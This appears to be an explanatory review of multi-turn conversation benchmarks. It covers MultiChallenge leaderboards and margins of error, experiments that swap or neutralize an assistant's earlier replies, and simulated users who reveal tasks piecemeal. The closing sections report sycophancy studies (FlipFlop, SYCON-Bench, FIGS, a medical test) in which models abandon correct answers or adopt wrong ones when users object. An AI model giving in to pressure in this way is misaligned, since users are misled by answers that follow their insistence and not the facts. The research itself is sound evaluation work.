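A test built from questions that certain models failed may also become easy quickly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The researchers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got only 20% of the remaining ones right when shown only the options. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 52% right under the same conditions.

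Because the conversations were chosen for model failures, a MultiChallenge score does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model that scores 40% does not necessarily mishandle 60% of conversations in which someone mentions an allergy. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a representative sample of such conversations, including those that went well, which the planner discarded. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call the four challenges common but do not report how often they occur.

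For their Chinese benchmark, Ye and colleagues labeled 1,875 real chatbot conversations and found a substantive problem in 1,354. Of those, 643 matched one of the six kinds of failure that the benchmark tests, which is useful evidence that it covers a good share of what goes wrong. But the conversations came from a pool already filtered for likely problems, so the count doesn't measure how often users run into these failures either.

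### Why the number of turns made no difference

Scores on MultiChallenge showed no visible trend as the number of turns increased. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from reasoning about the conversation, not from its length. That seems right for this test because the average conversation has only about 1,230 words, and every model they tested could take in far more.

The MultiChallenge results don't show that length is unimportant in general, because the test contains no conversation of more than ten turns. The selection rule could also hide a trend within that range. Conversations of every length were included only if at least three models failed them, which would tend to make them similarly hard even if longer conversations usually cause more failures. Because the history is fixed, a model's own errors also cannot accumulate. MultiChallenge tests whether a model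 can use information from a few messages back, and a good score on it is weak evidence that the model will cope with a long conversation.

### From 41% to 82%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in January 2025, at 41.4%, followed by o1-preview at 37.2%. These figures are averages of the four category scores, so one editing conversation counts nearly three times as much as one memory conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 69.6% for GPT-5, again with o3-mini as the judge.

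In February 2026, Scale AI revised the 54 conversations and made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge, which raised agreement with human raters by more than five percentage points (Gupta and Siegel, 2026, *MultiChallenge Update*). If agreement had still been 94% before the update, the new judge's would be above 99%, so the old judge had probably become less accurate. On the revised test, GPT-5 scored 63.2%, six points less than OpenAI had reported.

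Gemini 3 Pro led the revised ranking with 65.7%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 63.4% and then GPT-5. Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66% might be a "soft ceiling" for current methods. By April 2026, three models on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard had scored above 66%, led by Meta's Muse Spark with 75.5%. In late October, GPT 6.1 Sol led the leaderboard with 82.0%.

The best score has therefore doubled in less than two years, but the first and last figures come from different versions of the test. The revision probably explains little of the rise, since GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original judge and has 39.4% on the revised leaderboard. Most of the rise seems to reflect better models, but some may be due to how the conversations were selected, because they were hard for the leading models of 2024 in particular and newer models may have different weaknesses.

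Progress has also been uneven across the categories. In March 2026, the best score on inference memory was 82.0%, but the best on versioned editing was 57.5%, and the average model scored about 38.5%.

### How large a difference 273 conversations can show

Even if two models are equally good, one will usually score higher on a particular set of conversations by luck. For a model that passes a share p of n conversations, the 95% margin of error is approximately

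1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The last column of this table applies the formula to the top three models of October 2026, with n = 273 and all conversations weighted equally.

| Model | Score (%) | Published margin | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 81.95 | ±4.16 | ±4.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.70 | ±5.30 | ±4.9 |
| Muse Spark | 75.52 | ±4.05 | ±5.1 |

The margin of error for a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Between GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, it is √(4.16² + 5.30²) = 6.7 points, about twice the actual difference of 3.3, so the scores don't show which model is better. GPT 6.1 Sol leads Muse Spark by 6.4 points, which is slightly more than the 5.8 points required using the published margins but slightly less than the 6.8 required using those from the formula. As a rule of thumb, two models near the top can be ranked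 only if their scores differ by at least six or seven points, or 16 to 19 conversations.

Scale Labs uses a stricter rule and ranks one model below another only if their intervals do not overlap. All three intervals overlap, so by this rule the three models share first place.

Some of the other published margins are far too small to reflect chance in which conversations were included. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 59.0% with a margin of ±0.4, whereas the formula gives ±5.8. The small margins probably reflect how much the score varies when the same model repeats the test. A reader who took them at face value would see clear differences between models, but a different set of 273 conversations might reverse those differences.

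A paired comparison could detect somewhat smaller differences, because every model answers the same conversations. Suppose two models get different results on only 40 of them. If one model passes 27 of those and the other passes the remaining 13, their scores differ by only about 5 points, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. This comparison requires results for each conversation, which a leaderboard of average scores does not provide.

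The supposed ceiling at 66 was based on three models that scored within 2.5 points of each other, a much smaller difference than the test can reliably detect. Gupta and Siegel took the 0.2-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 as a sign of a plateau, but a change in the result of a single conversation would move the score by more than that. The category scores are even less precise. The best editing score, 57.5%, is based on 41 conversations and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

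### Audio MultiChallenge

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to voice assistants, using recordings of real people as the user. Forty-seven people recorded 452 conversations of three to eight turns. They had no script, but they were given a definition of the target failure and, in most cases, an outline of how to provoke it. Each person talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it failed. The voices and hesitations are therefore real, but the speakers were trying to make the model fail, much like the simulated user in the original MultiChallenge.

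The test keeps three of the categories and replaces versioned editing with voice editing, in which speakers correct themselves aloud, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." Some of the memory conversations depend on sounds. For example, a recording might have heavy rain in the background before the user asks what to wear. The conversation history is fixed, as in the written test. A model passes a conversation only if its last reply meets every criterion, and each conversation has nearly four criteria on average.

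The best model in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.7%. By October 2026 the leader was Gemini 3.8 Flash with 60.4%, a much slower rise than on the written test. The best score by then for a model that replied in speech was 48.5%.

The number of turns again made no difference, but the amount of user speech did in some categories. Average self-coherence across all models fell from 33.3% in conversations with up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes. The number of turns may be a poor measure of length. Gosai and colleagues also suggest that extra turns can help because the model can copy the good replies in its history, as in MT-Bench-101.

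Gosai and colleagues then tested whether a synthetic voice could replace the human recordings. For 385 of the conversations, they transcribed the recordings and had a speech model read the transcripts aloud. Models that replied in text passed more conversations with the synthetic voice, by 7.5% in relative terms. Gemini 3 Pro gained only a point, from 55.6% to 56.6%, while GPT Realtime rose from 24.2% to 29.4%. The gain was largest for voice editing, probably because the synthetic speech was slower and left out some of the hesitation. Models that replied in speech did slightly worse with the synthetic voice, by 2.5%, which they could not fully explain. The transcripts kept most of the speakers' own words, so the experiment measures only the effect of how people talk, not what would happen if a language model also chose what to say.

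## Experiments that change the conversation history

In MT-Bench-101 and MultiChallenge, the model under test continues a conversation that other models wrote. Its score predicts how well it will do in its own conversations only if the source of the earlier replies makes little difference. The source probably does matter. Suppose the scripted assistant in the grocer's test wrote "peanut-free" beside every dish it suggested. The model under test would then see several reminders of the allergy that it might never have written itself, and it would start with a basket that contained no mistakes.

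Several studies have measured the difference by keeping the user's messages the same and changing the assistant's messages. The effects are sometimes large, and their size and direction vary between models.

### Better replies in place of the model's own

*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,170 multi-turn queries with single-turn versions that put all the necessary information in one message. Most of the 11 models did worse in conversation, and the drop did not depend on their general ability. Llama-2-chat-13B scored 7.55 out of 10 on single messages, ahead of Vicuna-13B's 7.10, but fell to 5.47 in conversation, behind Vicuna's 6.45.

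To find out why, the researchers read 200 replies from five models, picking those with the largest differences between the two settings. In 99 of them, the model had ignored an earlier instruction. In 96, mistakes earlier in the conversation had misled the model, a failure the researchers call error propagation. These were extreme cases, so the nearly even split may not hold for ordinary failures.

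Distance seems to explain some of the ignored instructions. Qwen-chat-14B's score fell from 6.30 to 5.17 when six unrelated turns separated a document from the questions about it. It scored 6.18 when six turns came before the document instead, so the extra text alone did this model little harm. Neither placement affected GPT-4.

One study tested error propagation by running five models twice, once with their own earlier replies in the history and once with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. In one task, the first message sets a rule for the whole conversation, such as never using commas, and the score is the average number of replies out of ten that obey it. In the other, the user keeps adding requirements to a piece of work.

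| Model | Standing rule, own replies | Standing rule, GPT-4's replies | Added requirements, own replies | Added requirements, GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.71 | 9.89 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 7.29 | 6.58 | 7.38 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.64 | 7.32 | 6.37 | 7.15 |
| Qwen-14B | 4.43 | 7.00 | 6.11 | 6.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.21 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 7.17 |

Mixtral's score on the first task more than doubled. Under the no-commas rule, it had answered a question about the Mona Lisa with a sentence that began "Yes, the Mona Lisa". Once that reply is in the history, it serves as an example of breaking the rule. GPT-4's replies contain no commas, so each turn adds another example of following it.

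The better history also hid differences between models. The four weaker models' scores spanned 2.04 points when the history contained their own replies, but only 0.32 when it contained GPT-4's. GPT-4's own score hardly changed, which Kwan and colleagues attribute to it making fewer errors. But the replacement replies also came from GPT-4, so its history can't have changed much.

A further experiment separated the effect of good examples from the effect of mistakes. The models sorted documents into 13 categories, and the history contained other documents with labels. Mixtral was right 88% of the time with no history, 95% after correctly labeled examples and 57% after randomly labeled ones. A good history can therefore raise a model's score by providing useful examples as well as by sparing it its own mistakes.

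A model's own replies can also help it. In another task, the user asks about the assistant's last answer. All 11 models did better when given the conversation than when given a single message that condensed it, often because they could build on reasoning they had already written out. These models are old and much weaker than current ones, but studies from 2026 have also found that a model's earlier replies sometimes help and sometimes hurt its performance.

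### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 conversations of five to ten turns between people and chatbots and had four models answer the users' messages again. They compared the full history with several reduced versions, including one that replaced every earlier reply with a placeholder and another that used a one-sentence summary instead. GPT-5 judged which of two replies was better, and its quality verdicts matched one researcher's in 74 of 80 cases.

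One-sentence summaries of the assistant's replies often worked as well as the full replies or better. Placeholders lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, lowered it a lot. The replies mattered so little partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own.

Despite the paper's title, the main experiment used a fixed history of replies recorded in the original conversations, which mostly came from other models. In a second experiment, each model built up its own history. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did somewhat better when they could see the recorded replies, but in the second experiment both did better when Huang and colleagues removed the models' own replies. A test with a fixed history would thus have been misleading about whether these two models benefit from seeing their own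 earlier replies.

But the differences were small. For DeepSeek, the second result reversed when the judge read only the final answers, without the preceding reasoning. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 gave better replies when they could see their own earlier ones, so removing them does not help every model. Spoken-dialogue models also vary. In *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), three models generally gave less relevant and consistent replies with a history that included their own replies than with no history, while earlier turns mostly helped English models built on the Moshi system.

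Huang and colleagues also looked for "context pollution", in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model's new code kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. An LLM judge found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), and in 59 of 150 conversations.

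When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies causes the problem, not the length of the history. This is probably right, but the test was almost certain to come out that way, because a model can't repeat a mistake from a reply that has been removed. The test also doesn't show how often the new replies were better overall.

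### Replaying tasks with neutral replies

Tasks with a checkable answer can be scored without a judge's opinion. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 627 instructions from the "Lost in Conversation" experiments, in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. Five models, including Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, first completed the conversations normally. The researchers then replayed the recorded user messages, changed every model reply before the last to "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

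The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain of 0.027 is small compared with the average loss of about 0.19 when the five models received the instruction in pieces instead of all at once. But the average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the neutral replies erased useful drafts. Four models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. Of the 595 conversations that had failed a pass/fail test, 303 now passed, and 195 of the 1,329 that had passed now failed.

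Shortening the history does not explain the improvement. On a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the reply's length raised them by 0.068.

In another experiment, called Turn Surgery, the researchers neutralized one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one change improved the result. Luck probably accounts for some of the improvements, because the conversations were chosen for having gone badly and each offered several chances to improve. When the researchers reran 60 of the most influential changes twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

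In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 48 math problems in pieces, with a history that contained either the user's messages and the model's earlier replies or only the user's messages. Including the replies had a larger effect on weaker models.

| Model | Solved with own replies | Solved with user's messages only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
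| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Every reply had to end with either a final answer or a statement that the model needed more information, and Mistral-7B often failed by continuing to request information after it had everything. A history full of such requests may have made another more likely, much as Mixtral's commas led to more commas. Required phrases like these could therefore make a model's own replies more harmful to its later performance than they would be in free conversation. Dropping the replies also shortened the history and moved the user's messages closer together, so Şenol attributes the difference to keeping the replies but not specifically to what they said.

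A second study by Şenol had three models, including GPT-4o-mini, keep track of changing quantities, such as crates in a warehouse, for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. When a correct summary of the current quantities replaced the history, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% from turn 21 onward. This is weak evidence that a model's own replies hurt its accuracy, because the summary removed the replies, shortened the text and tracked the quantities for the model at the same time. Şenol did not run a version with only the user's messages, which would have separated these effects.

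As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply, the text of its repeated replies to the same question became slightly more alike, and its reasoning stayed almost as coherent. Agreement among the answers in those replies fell from 0.79 to 0.64, far less than accuracy did. A judge that rewards coherence and has no answer key could easily miss such a decline.

### The same request with and without a conversation

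*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) took requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test, and put up to seven related turns before each one. GPT-4 wrote all the assistant replies in those turns. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, then asks the assistant to describe a winning play as a commentator would. The second request makes sense on its own, so a model can answer it with or without the first.

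An LLM judge compared each model's reply in the conversation with its own reply to the single request. A win rate of 50% means the conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, GPT-5.2 47.6% and Qwen 3 8B 53.2%. Comparing each model with itself removes most of the influence of general ability, since a model that knows little about sports is at the same disadvantage in both settings.

A second measure compares each model's answers with GPT-4's single-turn answers, and its results differ for some models. GPT-5 Nano won 68.2% of these comparisons in conversation and 68.0% on single requests, so the conversation doesn't seem to have made its answers worse. Yet its answers in conversation won only 41.1% of comparisons with its own answers to single requests. Only the measure against GPT-4 corrects for the length of the replies. If models write shorter replies later in a conversation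 and the judge prefers long ones, length accounts for some of the apparent loss.

Graf and colleagues used a fixed history to control what each model had seen and to reduce noise. To check whether GPT-4's replies set too good an example, they replaced them with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scores changed by at most two points. The ranking stayed the same in the comparison with GPT-4, but the top two models swapped places in the comparison with themselves, although the researchers report that the ranking did not change. These results are reassuring for comparing versions of one model, but all six models were variants of Olmo 3 7B, and none had its own replies in the history. The requests were also written to stand alone, so the earlier replies had less opportunity to affect the models' answers.

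### Which way the scores move

A fixed history with good replies usually raises scores, because the model has good examples to copy and none of its own earlier mistakes in the conversation. Weak models gain the most, so the differences between models shrink. A fixed history can also lower scores, because it may contain errors the model would not have made and it leaves out any useful work the model would have done, such as writing down the user's requirements or asking an early question.

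Rankings can change when models differ in how well they recover from mistakes. Suppose model A gets 10% of replies wrong after a clean history, but 50% once it has made a mistake. Model B gets 12% wrong in either case. With a fixed, correct history, A looks better. With their own replies, A has an 81% chance of reaching the third turn without a mistake, so its chance of failing there is

0.81 × 10% + 0.19 × 50% = 17.6%,

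compared with 12% for B. The fixed history measures the 10% and the 12% accurately, but it never puts A in the situation where A is weak.

Real tests provide evidence of such reversals. In Kwan and colleagues' task with added requirements, Mixtral beat Mistral-7B when each model's history contained its own replies, but lost when the history contained GPT-4's replies. The clearest case is Li, Gao and colleagues' test of older question-answering systems on QuAC. On questions that the text could answer, GraphFlow ranked first of four systems with a fixed history, but third when people talked to the systems. The rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.4. When the history contained the systems' own answers, the order matched the human one exactly. These comparisons cover only four or five systems, and some of the differences are tiny, so they show that rankings can change but not how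 often they do among current models.

### What a fixed history is good for

Unlike the alternatives, a fixed history gives every model the same conversation and lets anyone repeat the test later. It also takes less compute, because a benchmark that scores only the last reply of a 40-turn conversation needs one reply per model instead of 40.

Controlling the whole conversation also lets researchers create a reliable answer key. Ye and colleagues decided against testing models directly on logs of real conversations because such logs are hard to reproduce and mix several causes of failure. Instead, they settled the correct answer and scoring for each task before inserting between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns. In one task, the answer depends on the user's early remark that they are in seventh grade, so the researchers rejected any added turn that implied the user was an adult. If the model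 under test had written the earlier replies, it might have repeated the remark just before the final question, which would have made the task much easier for that model.

A fixed history therefore suits questions about a single step, such as whether a model can use a detail from 40 turns ago or will correct an error inserted into the history. It also suits comparisons between versions of the same model, where any bias is likely to be similar for both. It is a poor way to estimate how often conversations with a model end well, because that depends on the mistakes the model itself makes and whether it recovers from them.

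*ThReadMed-QA* ran the same patients' questions with both kinds of history. This comparison gives a rough estimate of how much a model's own replies help or hurt it. It assumes that the user would have sent the same messages either way, a limitation that Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge for their own replays.

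## Controlled experiments in which a program plays the user

In other experiments, researchers keep the tasks the same but give a simulated or scripted user one awkward habit, such as withholding facts, and compare scores with and without it. If scores fall and nothing else has changed, the habit must be the cause. The main designs involve a user who reveals a task in pieces, a user who keeps objecting, and a customer whose goal the model under test has to discover.

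### A task revealed in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when users don't give all the details at once. One of their math problems concerns Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces:

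1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

If a model answers after the fourth piece, its answer will probably be three hours. When a later piece mentions the melting, the model has to discard that answer and start again.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It always opens with the overall question, then picks the remaining piece that best fits the conversation and rewords it lightly. For example, if the model under test asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user can supply the fourth piece. The order and wording of the pieces can vary, but their content is scripted, and the user reveals at most one per turn. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user runs out of pieces. The model gets credit for its best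 answer, so it has several chances instead of one.

The researchers did this with 600 instructions from six kinds of task. In two of these, captioning tables and summarizing documents, the user's side is simpler and no language model plays it. Fifteen models completed each task ten times under each of three conditions, in more than 200,000 conversations. In the first condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the second, it received all the pieces as a list in one message. In the third, it received them over several turns. These are the scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment:

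| Task | Original instruction | List of pieces | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software functions | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Math problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Document summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on every task when it received the pieces over several turns. Scores were on average 39% lower than with the original instruction, and strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones.

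The list controls for the effects of splitting an instruction, which also rewords it and could lose information. Models scored 95.1% as well with the list as with the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop in scores in conversation. The figure is high partly because the researchers had dropped any instruction for which the list scored less than 80% as well as the original in preliminary runs. But removing these badly split instructions makes the comparison between the list and the conversation fairer.

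The effect also depends on the task. When the researchers had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, neither did notably worse. A new sentence does not change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Lower ability or lower reliability

The same average can hide very different behavior, so Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and calculated three measures for each instruction. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs, then

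- average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

In their example, a model is given ten instructions. It always solves nine of them from a single message and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. In conversation, its average falls to 60. It might now always solve six instructions and never solve the other four, which would make its aptitude 60 and leave its unreliability at 0. Or it might solve each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, which would leave its aptitude at 90 but raise its unreliability to 90. Trying again would help a user in the second case but not in the first.

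The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

These measures are coarse for the four tasks that a model can only pass or fail. If a model solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100, so a drop from eight successes to three changes neither number. The small loss of aptitude therefore means that models could usually still solve a task occasionally, but they may have done so much less often.

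Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, helped little in conversation. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on single-message instructions but stayed at around 30 in conversation, where a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the exchange.

Another remedy was a final message that repeated all the pieces. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The final message contained everything GPT-4o needed, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered its score. The conference version of the paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), explains that this message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. Telling models at the start to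 expect incomplete instructions improved scores by only about one point.

Revealing one small fact at a time may seem artificial, so the researchers also split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Using just two pieces raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. The researchers conclude that the number of pieces matters little, which fits GPT-4o-mini's results better than those of GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept rising and reached 71 with eight pieces. These 31 instructions were also more complex than most of the others, which had only three to five pieces.

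The simulated user generally followed its instructions. In a manual check of 200 conversations, it revealed exactly one piece in about 96% of its messages, and its errors disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of the conversations. This is good evidence that faulty simulation did not cause the drop, but the check did not compare the simulated user with real people.

### Whether the user is too passive

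*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simulated user's passivity is central to the result. If a real person asked about the snowballs and the model replied that Jay needs three hours, assuming that none of them melt, the person might write, "No, you've forgotten that they melt." The simulated user would only mention the melting as one more fact. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model that lacks a detail makes a reasonable guess instead of asking repeatedly, and it treats the guess as approved if the user continues without objecting. On this view, the model can do the task but has misunderstood what the user wants.

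Other researchers repeated Laban and colleagues' experiment on the four pass/fail tasks with a few changes. They put the pieces of each instruction in a logical order because they believed the original experiment had shuffled them at random, although according to Laban and colleagues the simulated user chose each piece to fit the conversation. The logical order did not remove the loss in performance.

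Liu and colleagues then added a second language model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites the user's request as one complete message, and the assistant answers only that. To guide the mediator, another model compared a few failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks and wrote general rules for rewriting requests. The averages over the four tasks were as follows:

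| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces | Pieces with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning mode) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model, so the assistants clearly could do many of the tasks they had failed. Whether the user caused those failures is less clear. By the last turn, the user has revealed every piece of the request, and the mediator could reconstruct it from the conversation. A better assistant could presumably do the same without help. The mediator also kept the assistant from seeing its own earlier replies, and the replay experiments by Li, Li and colleagues suggest that hiding those replies is sometimes enough to improve results.

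Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, because vague messages leave out information that no model can recover. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides strong evidence against this claim for tasks of this kind. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task given in pieces as they would to the complete task. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance without using a mediator or learning from a stronger model.

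The objection about passivity remains, but the mediator tests it only indirectly. A more direct test would keep the assistant unchanged and compare the passive user with one that corrects wrong assumptions.

### How newer models handle missing details

Laban's team also reran its test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

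In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the simulated user's behavior more varied. The user can reveal facts gradually, change a detail given earlier, or switch to a related task. For example, it might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask the assistant to book a table. The last message always completes a task from an existing benchmark, so the researchers can score the result with that benchmark's answer key.

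In the main experiments, a program generates the user's messages from a set of rules and introduces new facts with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The messages don't depend on what the model says, so these are fixed questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.5 solved when the user made two changes of the kind listed, or two of each kind in the last row.

| User's behavior | Math | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
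|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the complete task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals facts gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changes details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Withholding facts did little harm in math but a lot in search. Switching tasks was the most harmful single behavior for math and database queries. Small differences are weak evidence, especially in software repair, where the test had 50 tasks and the apparent gain from changing details amounts to only two tasks.

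Part of the problem was that the models lost track of what the user wanted. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request in the math conversations, it was right 98% of the time after the user had revealed two facts, but only 82% after two switches. Restating the correct request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it was given the complete task.

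GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair when the user did all three things. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by looking through files. They doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which had reached it more often, and those models scored 76% and 72%. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how well the models understood the user, and the scores are not a fair comparison between models.

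The math results also show how much scores depend on the simulated user. Liu and colleagues and Tack and colleagues both used problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, while GPT 5.1 fell only from 98% to 97% in Tack and colleagues' when the user revealed facts gradually. Progress between models cannot explain the smaller drop, because GPT 5.1 is the older model. Tack and colleagues' user revealed the remaining facts in only two steps and signaled that it had left something out, which probably made it easier for the model to revise its answer. The model settings may also have differed.

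In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the design of Laban and colleagues to systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions into clues (for example, that a show's creator also voices a certain character) and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and several search methods. When the search used all the user's messages so far, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

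With a simple keyword search, systems lost 11.7 points when they received the clues as a list instead of the original question, then regained 5.2 when the clues came over several turns. The rewording had made the search worse, and searching again at each turn partly made up for it. Even without any search, rewording accounted for 2.5 of the 4 points that models lost. Researchers who compared only the original question with the conversation would have attributed the entire loss to the conversation.

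### Repeated objections

A user can also give all the facts and then dispute the answer. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, an early test of this, the user challenges the model's first answer and the researchers check whether the model abandons it, according to *SPINE* (2026). The original paper's title, *Are You Sure? Challenging LLMs Leads to Performance Drops in the FlipFlop Experiment*, gives the main result. If accuracy falls after a challenge, models must be abandoning right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Like MT-Bench-101, though, FlipFlop stops after one objection.

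*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations for measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The user's messages are all scripted. Some conversations are debates in which the researchers assign the model a position and the user repeats the same general disagreement word for word in every round. The others cover questions that imply a stereotype or are based on a false claim, and the user follows a fixed sequence of persuasive messages.

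An LLM judge decides whether each reply supports the position, opposes it or is neutral. The benchmark then records the round in which the model first abandons its position (Turn of Flip) and how many times it changes sides (Number of Flips). If a model's replies over five rounds support, support, oppose, support and oppose its position, its Turn of Flip is 3 and its Number of Flips is 3. A model that opposes the position from round 3 onward has the same Turn of Flip but only one flip, so it appears to have been persuaded rather than being inconsistent like the first.

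Repeating the objection word for word is unnatural, but it helps to isolate the effect of persistence, because a model that gives in at round 4 has heard no new argument since round 1. However, some changes may happen by chance, since a model's replies vary. If a model had a 10% chance of changing its position in any round without pressure, it would do so at least once in 41% of five-round conversations (1 − 0.9⁵). To measure the effect of objections, researchers need to compare them with neutral follow-up messages of the same number and length.

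The wording of the simulated user's objections determines whether a model that changes its position is being sycophantic or reasonable. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy test, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never gives a good reason to change position. SYCON-Bench therefore rewards stubborn models, whereas MT-Bench-101 also includes wrong answers that the model should correct. SYCON-Bench's judge also considers each reply separately, so it can miss a model that gradually softens its position without changing sides.

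In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. They tested whether a model would keep a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, switch when the user suggested the right one, and continue to withhold an answer while all the suggestions were wrong. Across 17 models, presenting the answers in sequence reduced accuracy and the ability to withhold an answer by an average of up to 30%, and by as much as 65% for some models.

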